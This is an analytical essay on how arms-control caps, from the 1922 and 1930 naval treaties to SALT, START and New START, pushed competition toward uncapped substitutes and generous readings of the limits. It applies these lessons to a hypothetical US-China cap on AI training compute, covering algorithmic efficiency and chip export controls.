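Daley considers an agreement that would be easier to accept than a cap. The United States and China would keep developing AI but would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if the two did not match.

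Daley's central claim is that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. Suppose the secretariat cannot tell from its records whether a large job is training or ordinary use of a finished model, so it asks for more detailed records. These settle the question but also reveal when a laboratory has started on its next model and how efficiently it uses its chips. The laboratory's government objects and has the records made less detailed. This leaves some doubt about what the chips are doing, which the agreement's opponents on the other side cite as a reason to demand even more access.

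Better analysis would not necessarily help, because AI that can detect a hidden training run in a set of records can probably also extract more of the developer's secrets from them. Records that both governments considered harmless when they signed might expose secrets two years later. Inspections of a missile's covered re-entry vehicles carried less of this risk, because an inspector who looked at the covers for 15 minutes and recorded a number left with very little that a computer could analyse.

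Nobody has tested the claim, because no such agreement exists, but it is persuasive about records of use and less so about a count of chips. A rival that learned a country had 400,000 chips would know something about its strength but little about what its laboratories were working on. This is another reason a limit on each country's computing capacity would be easier to check than a limit on what it trains. Counting the chips would still reveal where they were, which a government might want to hide if it feared sabotage.

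Daley does not claim that verification can create a shared interest in restraint. If a government believes that a large lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to let anyone watch, however discreet the inspectors are. Even governments that want an agreement have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The three inspections that Khrushchev offered and the seven that the United States wanted were political judgements on that question, not figures from seismologists. The American and Chinese governments would have to make the same kind of judgement even with better instruments for monitoring chips.

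## How competition moved to what was not capped

A government that accepts a cap on one kind of weapon still wants to be strong. Once it reaches the cap, it has money, factories and engineers to spare, and the best use for them is often the nearest uncapped substitute, which inspectors can't check unless the treaty covers it.

Suppose a navy can afford 100,000 tons of warships. Each 1,000 tons of battleship gives it one unit of fighting power, and each 1,000 tons of cruiser gives it 0.6. Without a cap, it builds only battleships and has 100 units. If a treaty limits it to 60,000 tons of battleships, it builds 40,000 tons of cruisers as well and has 60 + 24 = 84 units. The treaty has cut its battleships by 40 per cent but its power by only 16 per cent. If each 1,000 tons of cruiser gave 0.9 units, the loss would be just 4 per cent. If cruisers turned out to be better than battleships, the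 cap would make the navy stronger. Real navies need several kinds of ship and would have built some cruisers anyway, but a cap still pushes them to build more of the ships it doesn't limit.

Some substitutes already exist when governments sign a treaty, and others are invented later. Negotiators can name existing substitutes in the text if they agree to, but for later inventions they can only provide a way to amend the treaty.

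### The cruiser race

Cruisers were fast, lightly armoured ships that scouted for the battle fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping. Articles XI and XII of the Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, limited new cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Britain had recently built cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns and did not want to scrap them, which largely explains why the limits were so high.

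The negotiators left the total tonnage of smaller ships uncapped partly to get all five powers to sign. The Americans had wanted to extend the capital ship ratio to these ships, but France refused. This suited Britain, which according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire.

Most British cruisers of the First World War weighed between 3,500 and 5,500 tons and carried 6-inch guns. After 1922 few admirals wanted a cruiser that a rival's largest could easily outgun, so the treaty maximum became the normal size. *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on the defence website GlobalSecurity, describes the limit as both an upper and a lower bound on later designs. The article dates the start of the race to 1922, when Japan announced a large programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

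| Country | Cruisers with guns of about 8 inches laid down, 1922–1936 |
|---|---|
| United States | 18 |
| Britain and Australia | 15 |
| Japan | 12 |
| France | 7 |
| Italy | 7 |

Japan moved fastest to build cruisers. By 1927 it had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States, according to Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer and historian who defended the naval treaties shortly after the 1991 Gulf War. Japan's modern cruiser tonnage was therefore 138 per cent of America's, although its strength in capital ships was only 60 per cent. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* adds that in the 1920s France and Japan both used cruisers and submarines, which were not limited, to make up for having fewer capital ships.

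Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that limits on one weapon merely shift competition to others. He quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. The evidence that the treaty changed the design of cruisers is strong, since five navies with different needs began building ships of similar size within a few years. It is harder to show that the treaty increased their number. Japan had wanted more cruisers before the conference, and the American shortfall arose mostly because Congress refused to pay for new ships. Hoffman blames the disparity on the lack of a limit on cruisers, and thinks the Western navies would have been no bigger without the treaties.

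The cap still limited the most powerful ships of the day, even as competition moved to cruisers. An 8-inch shell weighed about an eighth as much as a 16-inch one, so no number of cruisers could safely take a battleship's place in the line of battle. Japan's extra cruisers offset only part of its deficit in capital ships.

The treaty also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers, whose total tonnage it capped well above what any navy had. In 1922 the United States had one carrier, of 12,000 tons, and an allowance of 135,000 tons. The treaty allowed it to finish two of its condemned battlecruisers as carriers, which became *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Hoffman concludes from their budget requests that the American, British and Japanese navies would all rather have spent the money on battleships. The US Navy's General Board ranked battleship modernisation first and new carriers last. Carriers mattered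 more than battleships in the next war, so the cap moved the navies towards the better weapon.

### The Geneva conference and the London limits

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva in 1927 to close the gap. France and Italy declined. The United States proposed limiting itself and Britain to between 250,000 and 300,000 tons of cruisers each. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, 15 of them large and 55 with 6-inch guns and a maximum weight of 7,500 tons each. Those ships would total up to 562,500 tons, about twice the American figure.

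The dispute over totals reflected a deeper one about what sort of cruiser each country needed. Britain had bases all over the world and wanted many small ships to watch its trade routes. It could not afford 70 ships of 10,000 tons, so it wanted every country to build smaller ones. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large ships that could cross the Pacific. It also worried that Britain could turn fast liners into auxiliary cruisers in a war, because Article XIV of the Washington treaty let owners strengthen merchant ships' decks in peacetime for 6-inch guns. American cruisers would need 8-inch guns rather than 6-inch guns to outrange such ships. The conference broke up in August 1927 after six weeks, and in 1929 Congress authorised 15 large cruisers.

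The London conference of 1930 succeeded by dividing cruisers into two categories at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches. Britain reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50, and Britain and the United States each got more of the type they wanted. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains that the Americans wanted heavy cruisers to escort the battle fleet, while the British wanted enough light cruisers to patrol the empire. Article 16, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets the totals for the end of 1936.

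| Category (tons) | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Overall, Japan came within a quarter of a percentage point of the 70 per cent it had asked for, although not in the heavy cruisers it cared about most. Separate categories let the negotiators give each navy something it valued, which a single total would not have allowed.

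The treaty also let navies exchange tonnage in one category for tonnage in another. A navy could move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the category that received it. The United States could give up any of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. The negotiators had in effect agreed that a ton of heavy cruiser was worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser. An exchange rate like this caps two substitutes together while letting each party choose its own mixture.

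The treaty lost two members when its coverage widened, because France and Italy did not accept the category totals. A clause allowed the other three members to exceed their totals if shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened them.

### Ryujo and the 600-ton boats

The 1922 treaty also left a gap for small aircraft carriers. It defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one did not count towards a navy's total. Japan was about to complete one such ship, the 7,500-ton *Hosho*, and in 1929 it laid down *Ryujo*, which its designers planned at about 8,000 tons. Ten ships of that size would have given Japan about 80,000 tons of carriers beyond its allowance of 81,000, without changing its official total.

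Article 3 of the London treaty closed the gap by redefining a carrier as any warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". *Ryujo* was then still on the slipway, and Japan never built the other nine. Since *Ryujo* would now count toward Japan's carrier limit anyway, the navy wanted more aircraft on it, and the designers added a second hangar above the first. This raised the capacity to 48 aircraft but left the ship top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild it within two years of its completion.

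The same treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan designed a class of torpedo boats to fit within the exemption and armed them much like destroyers. One, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 men died. Limiting the size of each ship, or exempting small ones, without capping their total tonnage encourages designers to fit as much as possible into the permitted hull, which can produce a bad ship.

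### More warheads on the same launchers

When Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I in 1972, the United States already had a substitute for additional launchers. In 1970 it had begun deploying missiles with MIRVs, warheads that can each be aimed at a separate target. It eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles. If each of these 1,046 launchers could previously hit only one target, the new missiles raised the total to about 6,600 targets without adding a launcher.

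Each government had proposed a ban on MIRVs in 1970 on terms the other was bound to refuse. The United States, which had already tested them, wanted to ban testing and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union had not tested any, so it offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

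The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them soon afterward. It was allowed to keep 308 heavy launchers, and each could hold a missile with ten warheads, for a total of 3,080 warheads.

| Year | American missile launchers | American warheads | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | About 4,000 | About 1,600 | About 2,000 |
| 1979–80 | 1,710 | About 10,000 | 2,348 | About 7,000 |
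| 1990 | 1,672 | 10,563 | 2,338 | 10,271 |

The warhead figures for 1970 and 1980 are rounded estimates and include weapons on bombers. The 1990 figures are the totals the two governments declared for START I, whose rules undercounted bomber weapons. The real totals peaked in the late 1980s, probably at around 13,000 for the United States and 11,000 for the Soviet Union.

The number of American warheads more than doubled in the 1970s, while the number of launchers did not increase. SALT I did not cause all of the increase in warheads, since the United States had decided on MIRVs years earlier. But the United States kept deploying them even after the ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, almost eliminated the missile defences they were meant to get through. Once neither side could add launchers, putting more warheads on existing missiles was the obvious way to get ahead or catch up.

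As substitutes for capped weapons, MIRVs also threatened peace more than cruisers did. A cruiser was a weaker version of a battleship, whereas a missile with ten accurate warheads was a better weapon than its predecessor. It was also a more tempting target, so the advantage of firing first grew even though the freeze held the number of silos steady.

### Cruise missiles and the SS-20

SALT I did not mention long-range cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft with nuclear warheads. They were developed mostly after the agreement. Both sides had built crude versions in the 1950s, but small jet engines and computers that could match the ground below to a stored map made later ones far more accurate. In the summer of 1972, within weeks of the signing, the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Congress for money to develop one for submarines. The air force later bought about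 1,700 of its own version.

The later treaties SALT II and START I counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles, but cruise missiles on ships remained outside the central limits. These missiles are small, and nobody found an acceptable way to check whether a particular missile carried a nuclear warhead. Alongside START I, the two governments instead declared separately that each would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea.

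The Soviet SS-20 missile fell outside the cap because its range was too short. The talks covered land-based missiles that could fly more than about 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-western Soviet Union and the north-eastern United States. The SS-20, which the Soviet Union began deploying in 1976, could fly about 5,000. From its bases it could hit all of Western Europe but not most American cities. It carried three warheads and was fired from a mobile launcher. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had more than 400 SS-20 launchers.

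The SS-20 used the first two stages of the SS-16, an intercontinental missile that SALT II would have banned, so the Soviet Union could use some of the same factories to build a weapon that did not count toward the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union also had military reasons to build the SS-20, since its older medium-range missiles were inaccurate and took hours to prepare. The cap probably made the choice easier without being the main cause.

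The Soviet SS-20 missile shows that a cap between two parties can move the danger onto somebody else. In 1979, NATO decided to put 572 American missiles of similar or shorter range in Western Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks. In 1987, eleven years after the first SS-20 deployment, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

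### What New START left out

New START limited deployed strategic warheads but not warheads in storage, and it counted each bomber as one warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers. The treaty counted those bombers as at most about 60 warheads. Both sides also had missiles with room for more warheads, which they could add from storage.

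New START also did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, such as bombs for fighter aircraft and warheads for naval missiles. American officials estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 of these, compared with about 200 for the United States. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it asked the president to seek talks on short-range weapons within a year, but no talks followed. Russia regarded its short-range weapons as compensation for NATO's stronger conventional forces and wanted to discuss other subjects, including missile defence.

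In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced several new weapons. New START limited intercontinental ballistic missiles, so it covered the Sarmat missile and the Avangard glide vehicle, which is launched on one. The treaty's definitions did not cover the others, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Either side could raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the treaty's commission, but the treaty did not require the other side to limit it. Such a clause gives the parties somewhere to argue about an invention, but its effect depends on whether they still want to agree.

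Costlow suggests that New START's limits may have led Russia to put more effort into intermediate-range and short-range weapons. This theory is weakened by the timing, since American officials later said that Russia had begun testing its illegal intermediate-range missile in 2008, two years before the parties signed New START. Putin attributed the weapons of 2018 to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. That may have been an excuse, but the end of that treaty's cap on missile defences explains a weapon designed to get around them at least as well as New START's limits do.

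In both centuries, negotiators knew about most of the important substitutes for the capped weapons when governments signed. They left out cruisers, submarines, small carriers, MIRVs, short-range weapons and stored warheads because including them would have meant giving up too much or would have prevented agreement. Only modern cruise missiles and Russia's newest systems were largely unforeseen.

### Substitutes for training compute

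The parties to an AI cap could foresee competition moving to substitutes for training compute, because developers already have several. The most important is better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, and attributes much of it to better data. In distillation, an effective technique, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. Under a cap, developers could use existing models above the limit to train new ones below it.

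Further training of an existing model is another substitute. It can teach the model to reason at length or use software tools, and it takes much less compute than the original training run. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit for this training, but Epoch AI says there is too little public data to estimate how fast it has grown, so negotiators would largely be guessing where to set the limit.

Developers can also replace some training with more computation at the time of use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, scored 50 on a widely used index of AI tests when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. That reasoning takes extra computation for every question. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's much larger Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. A country with plenty of chips would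 find it easier to supply this extra computation than a small group with few chips.

Finally, developers outside the agreement could train above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions against outsiders and, as a last resort, disrupting their projects. Outsiders were less of a problem for the naval powers in 1922, because the five signatories owned nearly all the world's battleships and no other country could build a rival fleet within a decade.

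### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After five years, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run 3⁵ = 243 times as large with the original methods, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed fell to a sixth each year, the multiplier would be 6⁵ = 7,776 and the equivalent run 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

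The threefold figure is an older estimate covering 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, of about three to four times a year, from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei and a study of AI prices. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because the price study measured the cost of running models and Amodei offered his number as a guess.

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

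C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute (using natural logarithms), and b is the quality of the methods and data. k was estimated at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same result therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

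The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. The annual gain is 4 times for the Llama 2 family and 20 times for Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, and found a gain of about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. At each of several capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with the least compute so far and measures how fast the compute requirement fell. For 2023 to 2025, the weighted average is a fall of about 60-fold a year and the median is 16-fold. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

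The last column of the table shows how long these rates would have to continue before a run at the MIRI limit could match GPT-6 Astra, which used roughly 500 times as much compute.

| Annual gain | Source | Gain after five years | Years until a run at the limit goes 500 times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate | 243 | 5.7 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 7,776 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 100,000 | 2.7 |
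| 20 | MIRI, overall estimate | 3.2 million | 2.1 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 778 million | 1.5 |

The larger estimates are not credible as forecasts. Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that its estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to almost 30,000× per year, and that newer models do better partly because developers train them for the tests. One critic withdrew a claim that two unusual models were driving the result, after recalculating without them still gave an average of 44× and the same median. Both sides ended up thinking that 3× per year was too low for catch-up algorithmic progress.

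The MIRI post measures only catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached with a large training run. They may use the original model to produce training data, and they know the goal is achievable. Under a cap, nobody would train new models at the larger scale, so developers would run out of better models to copy. At first this would hardly matter, because many existing models were trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

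Progress could also slow under a cap because, according to Epoch AI, some innovations help more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few such ideas at growing scale, a fixed limit would prevent some of it. But those experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by innovations that depend on scale.

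Ho and colleagues give a more useful number for drafting a cap. They estimate that at constant training compute, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the most capable models as compute grew. On that estimate, freezing the size of training runs would cut the rate of progress by a little less than half. Five years at 0.3 units a year would add 1.5 units, more than the 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The range for the 0.3 figure is 0.1 to 0.5, which is wide but far narrower than the range for the compute multiplier.

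Better training methods would also weaken the effect of a cap on each country's share of chips. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a country with a one-year lead in methods could train a better model than a rival with five times as many chips. If the annual gain is threefold, the country would need a lead of about a year and a half to match its rival. Under a strict ratio of chips, each country would therefore have a strong reason to put its best researchers to work on efficiency and keep the results secret.

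### Widening the cap, lowering it or restricting research

One remedy is to cap a broader category, as the naval powers did in 1930. For AI, this would mean limiting a country's total computing capacity for training, further training and everyday use combined. Owners could then not escape the cap by moving chips between these uses. But most of that capacity does ordinary work for businesses, hospitals and the public, so the cap would restrict far more than dangerous training. The parties could instead set separate allowances for training and use, with an exchange rate between them, as in the London treaty. They would have to revise the rate often, because new methods change how much training an hour of extra reasoning can replace. The agreement might also lose members, as the London treaty did when it added categories.

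Lowering the compute threshold over time would directly offset improvements in training methods. The MIRI draft allows the parties to change its limits, and Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement starts. If training efficiency tripled every year, the parties would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to hold capability roughly constant. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, they would have to lower it to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

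Verification would fail well before that. A single H100 at half its peak speed could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in three days, and the draft lets people keep up to 16 such chips without monitoring. Lowering the limit further would mean inspecting small companies, universities and eventually private homes. It would also outlaw more existing uses each year, including many that had done no harm.

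The problem would begin sooner, with runs just below 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts. If methods improved sixfold each year, then in about two and a half years such a run could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. If they improved threefold each year, this would be possible in a little over four years. The agreement would then forbid a large laboratory from training a model that a few people with 16 H100s could train unobserved in two weeks.

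Limits on research are meant to stop the methods from improving, so that the category and the threshold need to change less often. Scher and colleagues say that their limits would be narrowly targeted, with compliance checked through interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that their agreement as a whole would forgo some beneficial AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, although they think this risk would be lower than it is now. A research ban adds to both problems, because it would take useful work away from scientists who are nowhere near a dangerous system and give governments a reason to question people about their ideas.

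The ban would also be easier to write if progress came mainly from a few new algorithms. If Epoch AI is right that much of it comes from better data, the ban would have to cover activities such as filtering text, writing practice problems and saving an approved model's answers. Companies do all of these to improve their existing products, and an inspector would struggle to tell which results will end up in the next training run.

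## How parties stretched or broke limits they had accepted

Governments broke no treaty by building more cruisers or fitting MIRVs, because no treaty in force limited them, but they also pushed against limits that did apply to their weapons. Suppose a treaty limits a ship to 33,000 tons and a navy wants the qualities of a 36,000-ton ship. Its lawyers can look for a clause that permits the extra weight, though whether a generous reading is legal or a breach depends on who decides. Its designers can stay at 33,000 tons but make the ship easy to upgrade once the treaty ends, which is legal. Or the navy can build the larger ship and declare 33,000 tons, which is a breach.

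The 1922 naval treaty created no court or commission to hear complaints, though Article XXI let a party ask for a conference if changed circumstances affected its security. The nuclear treaties did create commissions, but the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, each had to agree to any decision. A complaint could therefore lead to a clarification or a bargain, but not to a binding verdict.

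### Generous readings

The United States stretched the 1922 treaty almost immediately after signing it. It wanted to finish two battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, as aircraft carriers. The treaty allowed 33,000 tons for each, but the designers expected nearly 36,000. Halving the engine power would have brought the weight down, but the navy refused because it would also have slowed the ships by about seven knots.

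The United States relied instead on the treaty's allowance of 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. The clause, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, lets owners reconstructing "retained" ships add this protection to "existing tonnage". It was apparently meant for later refits. The Americans applied it to two ships they were still building and listed each at 33,000 tons, and the other parties did not challenge this.

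This reading was strained but not absurd, because Article IX let navies convert unfinished hulls into carriers, and an unfinished hull could arguably count as existing tonnage. Each ship was about 9 per cent over its limit. Together they gained 6,000 tons that the United States would otherwise have had to take from its carrier total of 135,000. That is about two-fifths of the tonnage of *Wasp*, the 14,700-ton carrier the navy later designed to fit the remaining allowance.

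A dispute over the Soviet SS-19 missile had far larger consequences. The SALT I Interim Agreement prohibited converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what made a missile heavy. On 26 May 1972, the day of the signing, the American delegation announced that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The Soviet delegation had already refused to accept a common definition, so the American definition was not binding.

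The agreement also barred each side from significantly increasing the dimensions of its silos when modernising them, and the delegations took "significantly" to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent. They didn't settle whether only one dimension could grow or more than one. A cylinder that becomes 15 per cent wider holds 32 per cent more, and one that also becomes 15 per cent deeper holds 52 per cent more.

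In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace SS-11s with SS-19s, which could lift roughly three times as much. Most SS-11s carried one warhead, while the SS-19 normally carried six. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1975. The Soviet side replied, correctly, that it had never accepted the American definition. Critics in Washington called the missile a violation, but the Carter administration did not.

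SALT II settled the question in the Soviet Union's favour by defining a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the SS-19, the heaviest light missile then deployed. It also limited any increase in a silo's internal volume to 32 per cent, the increase that results from widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it.

The Soviet Union stayed within its launcher cap when it deployed the SS-19. Yet the 360 it eventually deployed could carry 2,160 warheads, 1,800 more than the same number of single-warhead missiles. The additional warheads were enough to aim one or two more at each of the 1,054 American silos, and later versions of the missile were accurate enough to threaten them. This lawful replacement changed the balance more than any outright breach of the naval or nuclear limits did. Negotiators who sign a limit on AI "training" before agreeing which kinds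 of computation the word covers can expect similar lawful workarounds.

Russia later accused the United States of exploiting the wording of New START. To meet the treaty's limit of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. In February 2018, when the limits took effect, Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that these launchers and bombers were incapable of using nuclear arms. It also objected to four silos that the United States had classed as training launchers and left out of the count.

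Russia objected to the United States leaving 101 converted launchers and bombers out of its New START count, because the conversions could be reversed. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the treaty's limit, so by Russia's count it had 901, about 13 per cent over the cap. The United States replied that the treaty required a converted launcher to be unable to use nuclear weapons but did not require the change to be permanent. The two governments argued about this for years in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. They extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the dispute and still had not settled it when the treaty expired.

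Russia was right that the United States could reverse at least some of its conversions of submarine missile tubes. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes to accept additional missiles, but barred the navy from spending the money before March 2026, the month after New START was due to end. With eight warheads on each missile, 56 more tubes could add 448 warheads, a serious reserve for a breakout, though the navy would also need the missiles, and each submarine would need time in the dockyard. While the treaty lasted, no public evidence showed that the United States had put any of the tubes back into use, and the dispute mainly gave Russia a standing grievance.

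An AI agreement that required a country to retire some of its chips would raise the same question. Locking a chip with software costs less than destroying it, and the owner could sell or reuse a locked chip if the agreement collapsed. A rival would worry about this, so the parties would need to write down whether a retired chip has to be permanently unusable or only locked for now.

### Designs at the edge of a limit

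Japan's *Mogami* class shows how closely a designer can approach a limit without breaking it. After the London treaty of 1930, Japan had used up its allowance of cruisers with 8-inch guns. According to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, it could still build 50,955 tons of cruisers with smaller guns by the end of 1936. The naval staff planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900 tons, 55 below the limit.

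The four larger ships each had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the maximum calibre for a light cruiser, in five triple turrets. From the start, the Japanese navy required that a dockyard be able to replace these quickly with twin 8-inch turrets. It also required the armour over the magazines to keep out 8-inch shells, as on its heavy cruisers. It replaced the turrets on all four ships in 1939 and 1940, when Japan was no longer bound by any naval treaty.

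Japan gave the last two ships of the programme 8-inch guns as well. In all, its heavy cruisers rose from 12 to 18, the same number as the United States had in 1941. The other navies had some warning, since Japan declared the number and calibre of the original guns, and the United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, which also carried fifteen guns. But the treaty gave them no remedy if a ship was built with turrets that were easy to replace.

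Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, did something comparable with American export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for sales to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips with a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links, and in March 2023 it announced the H800, a similar version of the H100.

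| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Needed a licence for China under the 2022 rule | Needed one under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The H800 could do about three times as much arithmetic as the restricted A100, but Nvidia could sell it freely because its links were slower. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both its arithmetic and link-speed thresholds, so slowing the links was enough to escape it. The 1922 definition of a capital ship had avoided this mistake by covering any ship that exceeded either its weight or its gun-calibre limit.

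Slower links handicap training because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, but engineers can reduce the loss by rearranging the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s in 2024.

The Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and making a processing score of 4,800 enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre to stop manufacturers from avoiding the limit by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores less than half of 4,800 but has faster memory than the H100, which makes it useful for running models. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20 too.

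In each case the American government alone judged the product and could rewrite its own rule, as it did in about a year for the A800. Under a treaty, it would have needed China's consent. The heavy-missile question took seven years to settle, and by then the Soviet Union had deployed several hundred of the disputed missiles.

### False tonnage

Navies that lied about their ships' tonnage mostly understated it by modest amounts. Italy declared its heavy cruiser *Gorizia* at the legal maximum of 10,000 tons. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives the ship's standard displacement, which excludes fuel, as 11,683 tons. In August 1936 an aviation fuel explosion damaged *Gorizia* near Tangier, and it went to the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. The British could examine the hull out of the water there and concluded that the ship was well over the limit.

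Britain does not seem to have pressed the matter. The treaty had only months to run, Britain wanted better relations with Italy after the war in Abyssinia, and it could complain only to Italy or the other signatories. Italy had also never accepted a limit on its total cruiser tonnage, so it broke only the limit on the size of a single ship.

Japan declared a false weight for the *Mogami* class, although the design itself was legal. Navypedia reports that the 1931 design already came to 9,500 tons, compared with a declared 8,500. A cruiser of 9,500 tons was allowed, but six would have needed 57,000 tons, over 6,000 more than Japan had available. Understating the weight let Japan fit six ships into an allowance that covered only five at their true weight.

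The designers had also saved weight by welding the hulls, which turned out to be too weak. *Mogami*'s hull deformed during its trials, and a typhoon soon badly damaged both it and its sister ship *Mikuma*. In 1936 the navy drew up plans to strengthen the ships and fit bulges along their sides for stability. These changes raised the standard displacement to 11,200 tons. Military Wiki gives 11,169 tons at the trials, before the bulges, but that figure probably includes some fuel, which standard displacement excludes. About 1,000 tons of the excess were therefore deliberate from the start, and much of the rest came from repairing a bad design.

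Counted at 11,200 tons each, the four ships exceeded their declared total by 10,800 tons, or 11 per cent of Japan's entire light cruiser allowance. The breach was smaller while the treaty was in force, because the navy did not finish rebuilding the first two ships or complete the other two until after the limits had expired.

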